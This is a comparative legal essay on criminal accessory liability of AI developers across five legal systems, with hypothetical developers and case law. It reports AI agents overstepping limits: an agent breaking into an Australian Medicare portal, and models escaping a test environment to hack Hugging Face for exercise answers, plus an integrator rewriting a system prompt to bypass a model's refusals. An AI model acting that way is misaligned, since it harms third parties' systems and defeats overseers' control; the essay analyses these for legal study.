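# When AI developers answer for their users' crimes: German, Japanese, Chinese, American and English criminal law compared

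## Accessories to crime and the AI developer

Complicity makes a person criminally liable for helping or prompting another person's crime. Legislators and judges developed it with human helpers in mind, such as a lookout, a getaway driver or a friend who lends a gun. Prosecutors now have to decide whether it also covers developers of artificial intelligence (AI), because people use AI systems to write scam messages, make illegal images and prepare violence. The Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Prosecutors had read ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman who opened fire at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it bore no responsibility, as Fortune (2026) reported. By September the attorney general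 also wanted new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026).

Nobody at OpenAI fired a shot, so the prosecutors are asking whether a company, or the people who run it, can share the guilt of a user they never met, when many other people use the same product harmlessly. Lawyers in Germany, Japan, China, the United States and England would each start from a different provision, and the facts they would need about the company's staff would vary.

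The principal is the person who commits the crime, which in these cases usually means the user of the AI system. An accessory is someone the courts punish for helping the principal. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to American criminal law for practitioners, makes the same distinction between primary liability, as when someone commits an assault, and secondary liability, as when someone helps to plan a burglary. Translators of the foreign codes use several words for the helper ("aider" for Germany, "accomplice" for China), and American and English lawyers speak of aiders and abettors. "Accessory" covers all of them here.

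### Act and mental state

For most crimes, a prosecutor has to prove a wrongful act (*actus reus*) and a blameworthy mental state (*mens rea*). Doing nothing can count as the act if the law imposes a duty to step in. An accessory's act is helping someone else commit the crime.

Suppose that a hardware seller sells a screwdriver to a burglar, who uses it that night to force a window. The seller has helped the burglary, whether or not she had any idea of it. She also meant to sell the screwdriver, so there is no doubt about her intention as far as the sale goes. What remains open is her attitude to the burglary, and here lawyers distinguish several mental states, which form a ladder from the most to the least blameworthy:

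- Purpose: she wants the burglary to succeed, perhaps because the burglar has promised her a share.
- Knowledge: he tells her that he will break into a house with the screwdriver, and she sells it at the usual price without caring whether he succeeds.
- Conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*): he asks which model will force a window most quietly, she thinks he may well be a burglar, and she sells it anyway, prepared to accept a burglary if one follows.
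- Recklessness: she sees the same risk, has no good reason to run it, and sells in the hope that nothing will come of it.
- Negligence: the thought of a burglary never crosses her mind, although a careful seller would have noticed his questions.

Conditional intent and recklessness are hard to separate, partly because the terms come from different traditions. In American and English law, recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk, and it includes the seller who accepts that a burglary will follow. German, Japanese and Chinese lawyers treat a person who accepts the harm as acting intentionally, and one who foresees it but trusts that it will not happen as merely negligent. The National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) includes this distinction in its text. Under Article 14, a person who clearly knows that an act will cause harm and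 "hopes for or allows" it acts intentionally. Under Article 15, a person who has foreseen harmful consequences "but believes that they can be avoided" is negligent. Nearly all AI developers foresee that somebody will misuse their product, so foresight alone does not distinguish the indifferent developer from the one who honestly relied on precautions.

American prosecutors can also prove knowledge by showing wilful blindness, meaning that the defendant deliberately avoided learning the facts. An example is a seller who interrupts her customer to avoid hearing what the tool is for.

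Courts have to infer a defendant's mental state, often from circumstantial evidence, and the inference is weak for tools with many uses. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Passau and a Bavarian cybercrime prosecutor, gives the example of somebody who writes an image-editing program that others later use to produce illegal pictures. The program's existence does not show whether the programmer intended that use or strangers abused an innocent product.

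Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request, makes the inference harder still, because the same request may produce different answers and a model may have abilities that its makers did not expect. Just Security's guide argues that this unpredictability tends to protect developers from charges as principals, and that the technology's many lawful uses make it difficult to show that developers wanted to further a crime. Both points are persuasive for a general chatbot but much less so for a model built for a single illegal job, because its design is evidence of what the builder wanted.

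### The basic provision in five legal systems

Germany, Japan and China have civil-law systems, in which lawyers work from a criminal code and the doctrine that scholars and courts have built around it. The United States and England have common-law systems, in which lawyers rely heavily on judicial precedent, although both now have a statute on accessories.

Section 27 of the *German Criminal Code* applies to whoever "intentionally assists another in the intentional commission of an unlawful act", in the translation on Gesetze im Internet, the German government's legal database. Article 62 of Japan's *Penal Code* (1907) reads, in the version on Japanese Law Translation, "A person who aids the principal offender is an accessory."

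Article 25 of China's Criminal Law defines a joint crime as one that two or more people commit intentionally and jointly. Article 26 covers those who organise or lead a criminal group or play a principal role, and Article 27 covers those who play "a secondary or supplementary role". Chinese law thus ranks participants by their importance, whereas the German and Japanese codes distinguish committing a crime from helping with it. On the wording of Article 26, a supplier whose contribution was decisive might even count as a principal offender. But the requirement that people act "jointly" weighs against holding AI developers liable, since most of them have never dealt with the user.

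In American federal law, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" an offence is punishable as a principal (18 U.S.C. section 2, as given in the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, *2471. 18 U.S.C. § 2*, 1998). The states have their own versions, including the Florida rule that the attorney general invoked against OpenAI. In England, under section 8 of the *Accessories and Abettors Act 1861*, anyone who shall "aid, abet, counsel, or procure" an indictable offence (broadly, one serious enough for trial by jury) is liable to be tried and punished as a principal.

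These provisions differ most visibly in sentencing. German and Japanese judges must reduce an accessory's penalty. In Japan, if the principal faces up to ten years in prison, the accessory faces at most five. Chinese judges must give a secondary participant a lighter or mitigated punishment or none at all. American and English judges may sentence an accessory as severely as they could the principal, but they may also give less. An accessory to murder can therefore face a much harsher sentence in Florida or London than in Berlin.

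The five provisions differ on the accessory's mental state. The German and Chinese provisions contain the word "intentionally". Article 62 of the Japanese code does not, but Article 38 bars punishment for acts without criminal intent unless a law provides otherwise. The American and English texts don't specify a mental state, and judges have had to decide case by case what is required. None of the five expressly requires purpose. A legislature can add that requirement, as the drafters of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, did. Article 25 of the statute, which the University of Nottingham's *Individual criminal responsibility* prints beside the German rules, covers a person who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it.

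Courts in all five systems agree that carelessness alone does not make anyone an accessory. In Germany and China, a negligent helper can be liable at most for a negligence offence of her own, and only where the code contains one. The systems disagree about how much more than carelessness is required. According to Just Security's guide, American law usually requires purpose, one of the most demanding standards. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, in their account of German law, treat conditional intent as sufficient. A developer who foresees crimes and accepts that they may happen could therefore be at greater risk of conviction in Germany than in the United States, even though the German penalty is lower.

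### Makers, hosts and integrators

"The developer" of an AI system is often several businesses with different powers over it. An AI model is a set of files containing numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model produces useful output. The model's maker carries out this training, chooses the data, decides how to refine the model afterwards, and can teach it to refuse certain requests. The maker also decides how to release the model. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, whereas a hosted model's files stay on the provider's computers and users send their requests there.

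A host runs the model for others. It can record requests, filter inputs and outputs, and close the account of a user who seems to be planning a crime. An integrator builds a product on a model that someone else made, as when a bank uses another firm's model in its customer-service chatbot. The integrator takes no part in the original training, but it usually writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each customer's messages and that customers normally do not see. It also chooses its market and prices, and it can often read the conversations in its product. If the integrator uses a hosted model, the host can end its access. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it is also a host.

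Just Security's guide has a similar division into creators, operators and integrators, but its "operator" is a creator that also offers its model to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Hosting deserves its own category because cloud companies also run models they did not make, and they can see misuse even though they had no say in the training.

The host of an AI model has chances to learn of a user's crime and stop it that the publisher of an open-weight model lacks. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues divide the production of an illegal image into stages: someone develops the model and publishes it, the user may download it, the user requests the image, the model generates it, and someone may then store or share the result. The maker of an open-weight model has no further part after publication, which may come years before the user has any criminal plan. It cannot see the request or recall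 the copies. A host's own computers generate the image, so a prosecutor can ask what the host did to detect and stop the crime. The publisher's liability depends almost wholly on what it knew and wanted on the day of release.

### Four example developers

Four invented developers, whose positions run from remote to close involvement, make it possible to compare the rules on the same facts.

Developer A makes a general open-weight model that can produce images, fits it with filters that block illegal material, and publishes it free of charge. A stranger downloads the model, removes the filters on a home computer and makes illegal images. A has never had any contact with this person and cannot see what happens on that computer. Like most people in the field, though, A knew when releasing the model that some people who download such models remove the filters.

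Developer B makes and hosts a general chatbot with a very large number of users. One user asks it about weapons, receives answers, and later carries out a shooting. The conversation passes through B's computers, so B, unlike A, can monitor it. The example leaves open whether any employee or automated system flags the conversation before the shooting. B offers this user the same service as everybody else, and does not design or advertise the chatbot for violence.

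Developer C is an integrator that sells an app built on another firm's model. That firm trained the model to refuse certain content that the criminal law bans. C rewrites the system prompt until the model produces this content, and paying users then ask for it and get it. C did not make the model and does not write the individual outputs, but it deliberately changed the model's behaviour and earns money from the result. In a real case with somewhat similar facts, a Shanghai court convicted the developers of Alien Chat, a companion app, as principals.

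Developer D trains an existing model further on examples of successful scams and sells it to people D knows are fraudsters. The buyers use it to write messages that trick victims into sending money. D plays no part in choosing the victims and takes no share of the proceeds. Since the buyers pay in advance, D may not much care whether any particular fraud succeeds.

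## What must be proved first: a crime, a contribution and someone to charge

To convict any of the four developers as an accessory, a prosecutor must prove that someone else committed a crime and that the developer contributed to it. The prosecutor also needs a defendant whom the courts can punish, which is harder when the developer is a company. Lawyers in all five systems accept these requirements, and a case can fail on any of them whatever the developer knew or wanted.

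### A crime by somebody else

An accessory's guilt depends on the principal's crime. In Germany that crime must be intentional and unlawful, but the principal need not be culpable, meaning someone the court can fairly blame. A thirteen-year-old robber is too young for a German court to convict, and a robber with a psychosis may be too ill, yet anyone who knowingly lent either of them a weapon is still an accessory. If the gunman in Developer B's case was insane when he opened fire, a German court could send him to a psychiatric hospital and still try B's staff for helping him.

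Most Japanese scholars take the same view. The traditional Chinese reading of Article 25 is stricter. Textbooks long assumed that every participant in a joint crime had to be old enough and sane enough to bear criminal responsibility. Some Chinese scholars, of whom Zhang Mingkai is probably the best known, now argue for something close to the German rule.

An American jury can convict an accessory even after another jury has acquitted the principal. The Supreme Court settled this in *Standefer v. United States* (1980), where an oil company executive had arranged holidays for a tax official at the company's expense. The prosecutor still has to prove at the accessory's trial that the principal committed the crime.

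English judges have occasionally gone further and not required the principal to have a guilty mind. In *R v Cogan and Leak* (1975), the Court of Appeal quashed one man's rape conviction because he may have believed that the woman consented, but upheld the conviction of her husband, who had brought the rape about. Somebody must still have done what the law forbids. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus driver reversed on his conductor's signals and hit two pedestrians. Magistrates acquitted the driver of careless driving because he had reasonably relied on the signals. The High Court held that the conductor could not have aided an offence that nobody had committed.

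Under German, Japanese, English and American federal law, the principal must also have at least attempted the crime, and the attempt must itself be punishable. Suppose the police arrest Developer D's customers after they buy the scam model but before they write to any victims. Nobody has attempted a fraud yet, so D is not an accessory, even though D knew exactly what the customers planned. China is the exception, at least on paper, because Article 22 of its code makes preparing the tools for a crime punishable in general. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, would also allow someone who merely tried to help to be convicted of attempt. Legislatures have covered some of the remaining cases with separate offences.

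Developer C's case is different because its customers may not be committing a crime. A person who orders an image of child abuse from C's app commits a crime in most places, and C can be that person's accessory. Many obscenity laws, however, apply only to those who produce or distribute the material, not to those who read it. The Chinese offence in the Alien Chat case covers people who act for profit, which a private customer of a companion app does not do. Where the customers commit no crime, C cannot be their accessory, and a prosecutor can charge it only as a principal.

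### An agent with no human principal

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending in June 2026. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. They reported no evidence that the model had read patient records.

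The Australian case is a good test of the five systems, although Australia is not one of them. On the published account, whoever set the task wanted information about medical spending, and no human wanted a break-in or told the agent to attempt one. An intentional crime would therefore have no human principal. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) distinguishes violations that people commit with AI from violations by AI, and reports that some scholars use the term "hard AI crime" where nobody can trace the harm to a person's wrongful act. Most scholars reject the idea that the agent itself could be the principal. Coco agrees with them, because an AI system as usually understood has no awareness and punishment would be meaningless to it.

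So there is no crime that anyone could have aided. The engineers who switched off the safeguards and the company that hosted the model may have been careless, even grossly so, but they did not help anybody commit a crime. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that some specialists still want a prosecution. Under any of the five systems, the prosecutor would have to treat the company or a member of its staff as the principal.

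This gap exists only when no human being wants the break-in. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of the creator of a self-replicating program that spread through university, government and military computers with no further direction from him. Someone who orders an agent to break into a portal is in a similar position. That person is the principal, the agent is a tool, and a supplier who knowingly equipped the person may be an accessory.

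A harder case is the user who tells an agent to get the data however it can, suspecting that it may hack something. In Germany, conditional intent is enough for the offence of gaining unauthorised access to protected data, so this user may well be a principal. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to intentional or knowing access, and suspicion falls well short of that. German prosecutors could therefore find a principal, and perhaps an accessory to his crime, where American prosecutors would find neither.

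The supplier may also know more than the customer. A bank might run an agent on Developer B's hosted model while B's engineers know that the agent breaks into other firms' systems when it gets stuck, and hide this from the bank because they want the data it brings back. The bank would have no criminal intent, so B would not be its accessory in Germany. But under German law, a person who commits a crime "through another", typically by exploiting that person's ignorance, is a principal. Under American federal law, so is anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself. B's engineers would therefore face the more serious charge of committing the crime as principals.

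American and British lawyers had already been debating a larger incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that the models were supposed to score well on a set of hacking exercises and looked for the answers on Hugging Face's systems. The English law firm points out that an offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person who intends to secure unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended that.

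American lawyers see the same obstacle. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that an agent's own intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies" (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). The same report quotes the FBI director, Kash Patel, who wants to pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, and to spare those who lawfully make something that a criminal then alters. That approach would favor Developer A, but a director's remark at a hearing does not bind prosecutors. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a possible charge of recklessness, but the provision they rely on still requires intentional access.

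*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that this impasse is avoidable because legal intent has never described anyone's actual mental state. On this view, courts infer intent, impute it and sometimes invent it in order to allocate blame. This is a fair description of much of private law, but it is less convincing for crimes, where judges who impute intent to a company have normally started with an employee who had it. If a court did impute the agent's goal to OpenAI, the company would become a principal, and the law of accessories would not change.

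Others prefer new legislation. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* proposes a new corporate offence on the ground that no existing crime squarely fits what the agents did. According to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, American lawmakers are weighing the hacking statute against consumer-protection rules and new federal law. A corporate offence requires a corporation to charge, and in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026), the founder of the AI Rights Institute, identifies agents without owners as the remaining problem.

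### How much help is enough

If there is a principal, the prosecutor has to connect the developer with the crime. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), Germany's highest criminal court, repeated its usual formula in decision 4 StR 482/24 (BGH, 2025). Under that formula, help is any act that furthers the principal's success, even if it did not cause that success, and support for a preparatory step is enough. *Übersicht*, a teaching sheet for law students in Freiburg by Kunovic, Wache and Degen, reports that the prevailing academic opinion instead requires the help to have been a cause of the completed crime.

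The two positions differ less than they seem to. A fraudster who uses Developer D's model could have found another one, but the victim paid in response to a message that D's model wrote. Most scholars accept that as a cause, because they look at the crime as it happened and ignore what might have happened otherwise. The difference matters when the help had no effect on the result. Suppose that the gunman asked Developer B's chatbot how to load a weapon but already knew the answer. A scholar would ask what the chatbot changed, and eventually so would a judge, who must at least find that the answer furthered the crime in some way. The prosecutor could instead argue psychological help, which most German lawyers accept if it strengthened the principal's resolve, but it is hard to prove that a chatbot's answer did so, particularly if the gunman is dead.

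Since 1949 the Japanese Supreme Court has described an accessory as someone who makes another's crime easier, by physical or other means. In 1990 the Tokyo High Court applied this to the murder of a jeweller. The killer had planned to shoot his victim in a basement, and the accused sealed its gaps so that nobody outside would hear. The killer shot the man in a moving car instead. The judges decided that sealing the basement was not help, because it did nothing for the killing that took place and had not encouraged the killer. They convicted the accused for following in another car, because that had encouraged the killer. On this reasoning, Developer A has not helped a user who downloads its model, gives up on it and makes his illegal images with a different program.

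American law requires an affirmative act, as Just Security notes, but the act may be tiny. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a case about a drug deal in which somebody fired a gun, the Supreme Court summed up the old rule as "every little bit helps" and held that helping with one part of a crime can count as helping with the whole. The help doesn't have to be decisive either. An Alabama judge named Tally learned that his brothers-in-law were riding out to kill a man and that somebody had sent the man a warning by telegraph. Tally wired the operator not to deliver the warning. In 1894 the Alabama Supreme Court held that he had aided the killing even if the victim would have died anyway, because making the killing easier was enough.

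English judges take much the same approach. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court explained that the prosecution need not prove that the help had any effect on the principal's conduct or on the outcome. When a crowd encourages an attacker, for example, nobody could show which voice made the difference. But help may be so distant from the crime in time, place or circumstances that it is no longer realistic to regard the crime as assisted by it. The court left this to the jury as a question of fact and degree. Developer A, whose model a stranger downloads and alters years after its release, could rely on this limit.

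China's code has no equivalent formula, and scholars there draw heavily on the German and Japanese debate.

None of these tests protects the developers much. Developers B, C and D contributed something under each of them, and so did A if the stranger used A's model for the images. Almost any useful tool would pass these tests, so the courts have to distinguish toolmakers from accomplices mostly by their mental state and, in Germany, by special rules for neutral acts.

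The contribution does affect how many offences the accessory commits. The BGH counts one act of help that serves several crimes as one offence, and separate acts that serve separate crimes as several. A's single upload would probably be one offence, however many people misused the model. D, who sells to one gang after another, would commit a new offence with each sale.

### Help to a helper

A base model may reach a criminal user through a firm that trains it further for a particular purpose (fine-tuning) and an integrator that builds an app on the result. The base model's maker has then helped only the next firm in the chain.

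German law can punish someone for helping a helper. The BGH confirmed this in the same decision, reasoning that whoever supports an accessory's help contributes indirectly to the crime itself. The accused ran a construction company and hired a series of subcontractors that failed to pay social security contributions for their workers. A businessman identified as S. C. had run most of these firms. The last one belonged to another man, O. C., and S. C. helped him by finding workers, orders and an estimator. The regional court in Münster convicted the accused of helping S. C. to help O. C.

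The BGH quashed that part of the verdict because the findings identified no specific act by which the accused had supported S. C.'s assistance. The lower court had found that he decided to start and maintain a business relationship with O. C.'s firm, but the BGH thought this finding worthless. It upheld the guilty verdicts on three other counts because the accused had done specific things, such as arranging the transfer of contracts from one short-lived company to the next and keeping misleading records of hours worked.

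Suppose that Developer D built its scam model on a base model from a large laboratory. D is an accessory to its customers' frauds, and the laboratory has supported D. If D simply downloaded an open-weight model, the laboratory's only specific act was publishing it, before D had any plan. If D trained the model through the laboratory's paid service, there may be other specific acts, such as an employee raising D's usage limit after seeing the training examples or helping D's staff get round a filter. A German prosecutor would have to name such an act, because having D as a customer would not be enough. The employee must also have had intent covering both the help and the customers' fraud.

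In 1969 Japan's Supreme Court ruled on a man who had lent obscene films to an acquaintance, knowing that the acquaintance or his customers would show them to an audience. A customer did, and the court held that the lender had indirectly aided the customer's crime, although he had not chosen the customer. The decision is unfavourable to model makers, who also supply intermediaries without choosing the final user. But a general model, unlike obscene films, has many uses apart from crime.

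English and American lawyers have less need for a special doctrine. An English accessory need not have dealt with the principal, and the killers in Tally did not know of the judge's telegram. The number of links in the chain matters mainly as evidence, because a distant supplier is less likely to have known about the crime. In England, such a supplier may also persuade the jury that the help was too remote. Suppliers far from the crime in a long chain are probably safest in China, where the parties must have acted jointly.

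### People and firms

Only human beings can commit crimes under German law. If Florida's investigation of OpenAI took place in Berlin, prosecutors would have to look for particular employees who had intentionally helped the gunman. The firm could still face a non-criminal, administrative fine under the Act on Regulatory Offences if someone in a leading position committed an offence or failed to supervise staff properly. The fine can run to millions of euros, and the authorities may raise it further to take away the firm's profit.

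This exposes individuals, but in an AI company it may be hard to single out the person responsible for what a system does, because programmers, engineers, managers and others each contribute to it. Coco describes this as a "problem of many hands". An engineer may know that a model writes good scam messages but not who buys it, while the sales manager may know the buyers but nothing about the training. Under German law, neither is guilty because of what the other knows. An independent programmer who does everything alone is much easier to convict.

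In Japan the Penal Code likewise applies only to human beings, but many other statutes, including the Copyright Act, contain dual-liability clauses, which let a court punish both the employee who broke the law and the employer. The Supreme Court has justified these clauses by presuming that the employer was careless in choosing or supervising the employee, which the employer may rebut. A Japanese AI firm can therefore be fined when an employee infringes copyright for the business, but not when an employee helps someone commit murder.

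Chinese courts can convict a company of what the code calls a unit crime, but only where the law provides for a unit version of the offence. They fine the company and also punish the managers directly in charge and other staff directly responsible. Where the law provides no unit version, the courts can still punish the individuals who planned or carried out the act.

American federal law exposes the company most. The leading case is *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The railroad's assistant traffic manager had secretly refunded part of the published freight rate to sugar shippers, in breach of a federal statute. A jury convicted both the manager and the railroad, and the railroad was fined $108,000. It objected that the punishment fell on innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that most business went through corporations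 and that exempting them would remove the only effective means of preventing such abuses. The statute in that case expressly attributed employees' acts to the carrier, but lower courts have since applied the principle to federal crimes generally. A company is liable for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the employee is junior and disobeys instructions.

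The company's guilt still has to start with a person. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* uses the example of a small trading firm whose AI agent trades when the staff are away to show that corporate liability depends on "the wrongful intent of specific employees". If the agent breaks the law and no employee wanted it to, there is no intent to attribute to the firm. Some courts have allowed juries to add up what different employees knew, as in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), which concerned unreported cash withdrawals. That might help prosecutors of Developer B if one team saw the gunman's messages and another understood the danger, but it would not prove a purpose that no individual had.

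English judges traditionally attributed to a company only the guilt of its "directing mind and will", which in practice meant the board and a few top executives. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the supermarket chain escaped conviction over a misleading price because the person at fault was only a store manager. Parliament changed the rule for economic crimes, including fraud, in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A company now commits the offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within the scope of their authority, and the government proposed extending this to all offences in its Crime and Policing Bill. At an AI laboratory, the head of a product division would probably count as a senior manager, but a safety reviewer who reads flagged conversations would not.

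The differences are easiest to see in a single example. A junior sales manager at Developer D's firm sells the scam model to fraudsters, for the firm's benefit and with whatever mental state the local law requires. The fraudsters then cheat their victims.

| System | The sales manager | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Accessory to fraud | No conviction; a fine is possible if a leading person took part or failed to supervise |
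| Japan | Accessory to fraud | No liability, because fraud is a Penal Code offence with no dual-liability clause |
| China | Participant in a joint crime | No conviction for ordinary fraud, which is not a unit crime; a separate offence may apply |
| United States (federal) | Punishable as a principal | Guilty through the manager's act |
| England | Accessory to fraud | Not guilty as an accessory unless a senior manager was also involved |

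## Purpose and knowledge in American and English law

American and English law have no counterpart to the German rules for neutral acts, which are everyday or professional acts that are lawful in themselves but happen to help a criminal. A common-law judge who wants to protect an honest hardware seller therefore has to look at the seller's state of mind. Judges treat the ordinariness of a sale as evidence of it. The defence will argue to the jury that a shopkeeper who sells a common article at the usual price probably has no interest in what the customer does with it.

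The outcome then depends on what "intend" means. Suppose a seller knows her customer is about to burgle a house and accepts his money without caring whether the burglary succeeds. Most American judges would require purpose, which she lacks, while English judges would probably call her an accessory.

### The American purpose test

The American rule comes from *United States v. Peoni* (1938), in which Judge Learned Hand had to decide how far a seller is responsible for what happens after the sale. Peoni sold counterfeit bills in the Bronx to Regno, who sold them to Dorsey. Police arrested Dorsey as he tried to spend them in Brooklyn. All three men knew the bills were fake. Prosecutors charged Peoni as an accessory to Dorsey's possession, arguing that he knew Regno would probably resell the bills to someone who also knew they were fake.

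Hand accepted that the argument would succeed in a civil suit, where an innocent person who ended up with the bills could recover the loss from Peoni. He rejected it for criminal liability. He traced the words of the federal statute back through Blackstone and Coke to medieval English law and concluded that all of them, even the colourless "abet", implied a purpose. Peoni wanted Regno's money and had no interest in what Regno did next, so the court reversed his conviction. Under Hand's test, an accessory must associate himself with the venture, take part in it as something he wants to bring about, and "seek by his action to make it succeed". The U.S. Supreme Court adopted these words in *Nye & Nissen v. United States* (1949), and lower courts have repeated them since.

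Judge John Parker, of the federal appeals court in Virginia, disagreed with Hand. In *Backun v. United States* (1940), he wrote that someone who sells a gun to a man he knows is planning a murder could hardly escape conviction by showing that he was merely paid full price. Parker regarded knowingly supplying a felon as a choice to help, whatever the seller hoped for.

The American Law Institute had to choose between the two views when it drafted the Model Penal Code. An early draft would have held people liable for knowingly giving a criminal substantial help. The members rejected that rule, and section 2.06, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Accomplice Liability*, requires "the purpose of promoting or facilitating the commission of the offense". This requirement does not extend to the results of the crime. If two men urge a friend to race his car through a town and he kills a pedestrian, they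 can be accomplices to the killing even if they wanted him only to race.

The accessory statutes in Washington and Indiana require only knowledge, not purpose. New York kept the purpose requirement but created a lesser offence, criminal facilitation, for some helpers who lack purpose.

### Sellers who know what their customers do

Hand soon applied his test to ordinary suppliers. In *United States v. Falcone*, the defendants had sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers. Hand wrote that a seller does not become a party to the buyer's crime merely by carrying on a lawful trade, even if he knows what the buyer is doing. To become a party, he must promote the venture and have a stake in its outcome.

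A jury had convicted the suppliers, and Hand's court reversed the convictions. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the reversal on the narrower ground that the evidence did not show that the suppliers knew of a conspiracy among the distillers. The Court expressly declined to consider the government's argument that anyone who knowingly sells materials for illegal distilling is guilty as a conspirator or an accessory.

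Three years later the Court upheld a conviction in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). A drug wholesaler had sold a doctor in a small South Carolina town more than 300 times the morphine his practice could normally have needed. The company had actively promoted bulk sales and ignored repeated warnings about them. The justices reasoned that goods differ in how readily buyers put them to criminal use. They thought a seller of morphine on that scale was more likely than a seller of sugar to know of the buyer's criminal plans, and that continuing to sell was stronger evidence of what the seller wanted.

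Neither judgment contains a general rule for suppliers. Fleming tried to derive one for the California Court of Appeal in *People v. Lauria* (1967). Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service, and some of his customers were prostitutes. An undercover policewoman signed up and hinted that she was a prostitute, and the office manager told her that the service was discreet. After his arrest, Lauria told the police that he had only nine or ten prostitutes among his customers, while a competitor had 60 or 70. "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them," he said. He also admitted that he knew one customer was a prostitute because he had been her client.

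His knowledge was therefore beyond dispute, and the only question was whether he intended to further prostitution. Justice Fleming described several situations in which a jury may infer that intention from knowledge:

- The seller has a stake in the crime, for example because he charges criminals inflated prices. An English court had convicted a man who rented a room to a prostitute at a grossly excessive rate.
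- The goods have no legitimate use. Marked cards and crooked dice are the usual examples, and Developer D's scam model is a fairly close modern equivalent.
- The volume of sales far exceeds any lawful demand, as with the morphine, or criminals make up a large part of the seller's business.
- The crime is very serious. A seller of petrol who knows that the buyer is making firebombs for terrorists is an accomplice on that knowledge alone.

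None of this applied to Lauria. He charged normal rates for a service that nurses and photographic models also used, and prostitution was only a misdemeanour. The court upheld the dismissal of the indictment but left open whether knowledge would always be enough for a felony.

The first three situations can all be read as evidence of purpose, since a seller who profits from the crime itself, or whose product is useless without it, probably wants it to happen. In the fourth, the seller may be indifferent to the crime, as somebody who sells petrol to a terrorist may be to the fire. Fleming in effect replaced purpose with a duty to refuse, which he justified by the gravity of the harm, and Parker had already reached the same result more directly. American judges therefore disagree about whether knowledge is enough, and for grave crimes the question is more open than the phrase "purpose test"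 suggests. *Falcone*, *Direct Sales* and *Lauria* were also conspiracy cases, in which the prosecution has to prove some kind of agreement, whereas an accessory need not have agreed to anything.

The Supreme Court returned to the issue in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), in which somebody fired a gun during a drug deal. The justices held that an accessory to the crime of using a gun in a drug crime must intend the whole offence, including the gun. An accessory who knew about the gun early enough to walk away, but stayed, met this requirement. This looks like a knowledge test, and the dissenting justices complained that it blurred the line between purpose and knowledge. The majority limited it to people who actively take part in a crime. In a footnote, they declined to say whether a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used", would be guilty.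 An AI developer is in much the same position as the shop owner.

### Civil cases on platforms, guns and internet access

American judges have come closer to an answer in civil suits for damages against companies that supplied a wrongdoer. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies knew Islamic State was using their platforms to recruit and raise money and had not done enough to remove the group. The Supreme Court, drawing on criminal cases, unanimously rejected the claim because the platforms had treated Islamic State like every other user and the plaintiffs could not connect the service to the particular attack.

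In 2025 the justices applied this to gun makers in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Mexico alleged that American manufacturers were supplying dealers who sold to drug cartels. The Court had little doubt that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico could not show that the manufacturers knew which dealers were responsible, or that they gave those dealers anything extra. The Court came close to a doctrine of neutral acts when it wrote that a business's "routine and general activity" will probably not make it an accessory just because a criminal occasionally benefits. But this describes only what is likely, and a judge could still find purpose behind a routine sale.

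The U.S. Supreme Court then gave internet providers a still more favourable rule in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Record companies had sent Cox, a provider with about six million subscribers, 163,148 notices of illegal music sharing over roughly two years. Cox warned and suspended subscribers but disconnected only 32 for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies one billion dollars. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, which can be proved only by showing that it actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use.

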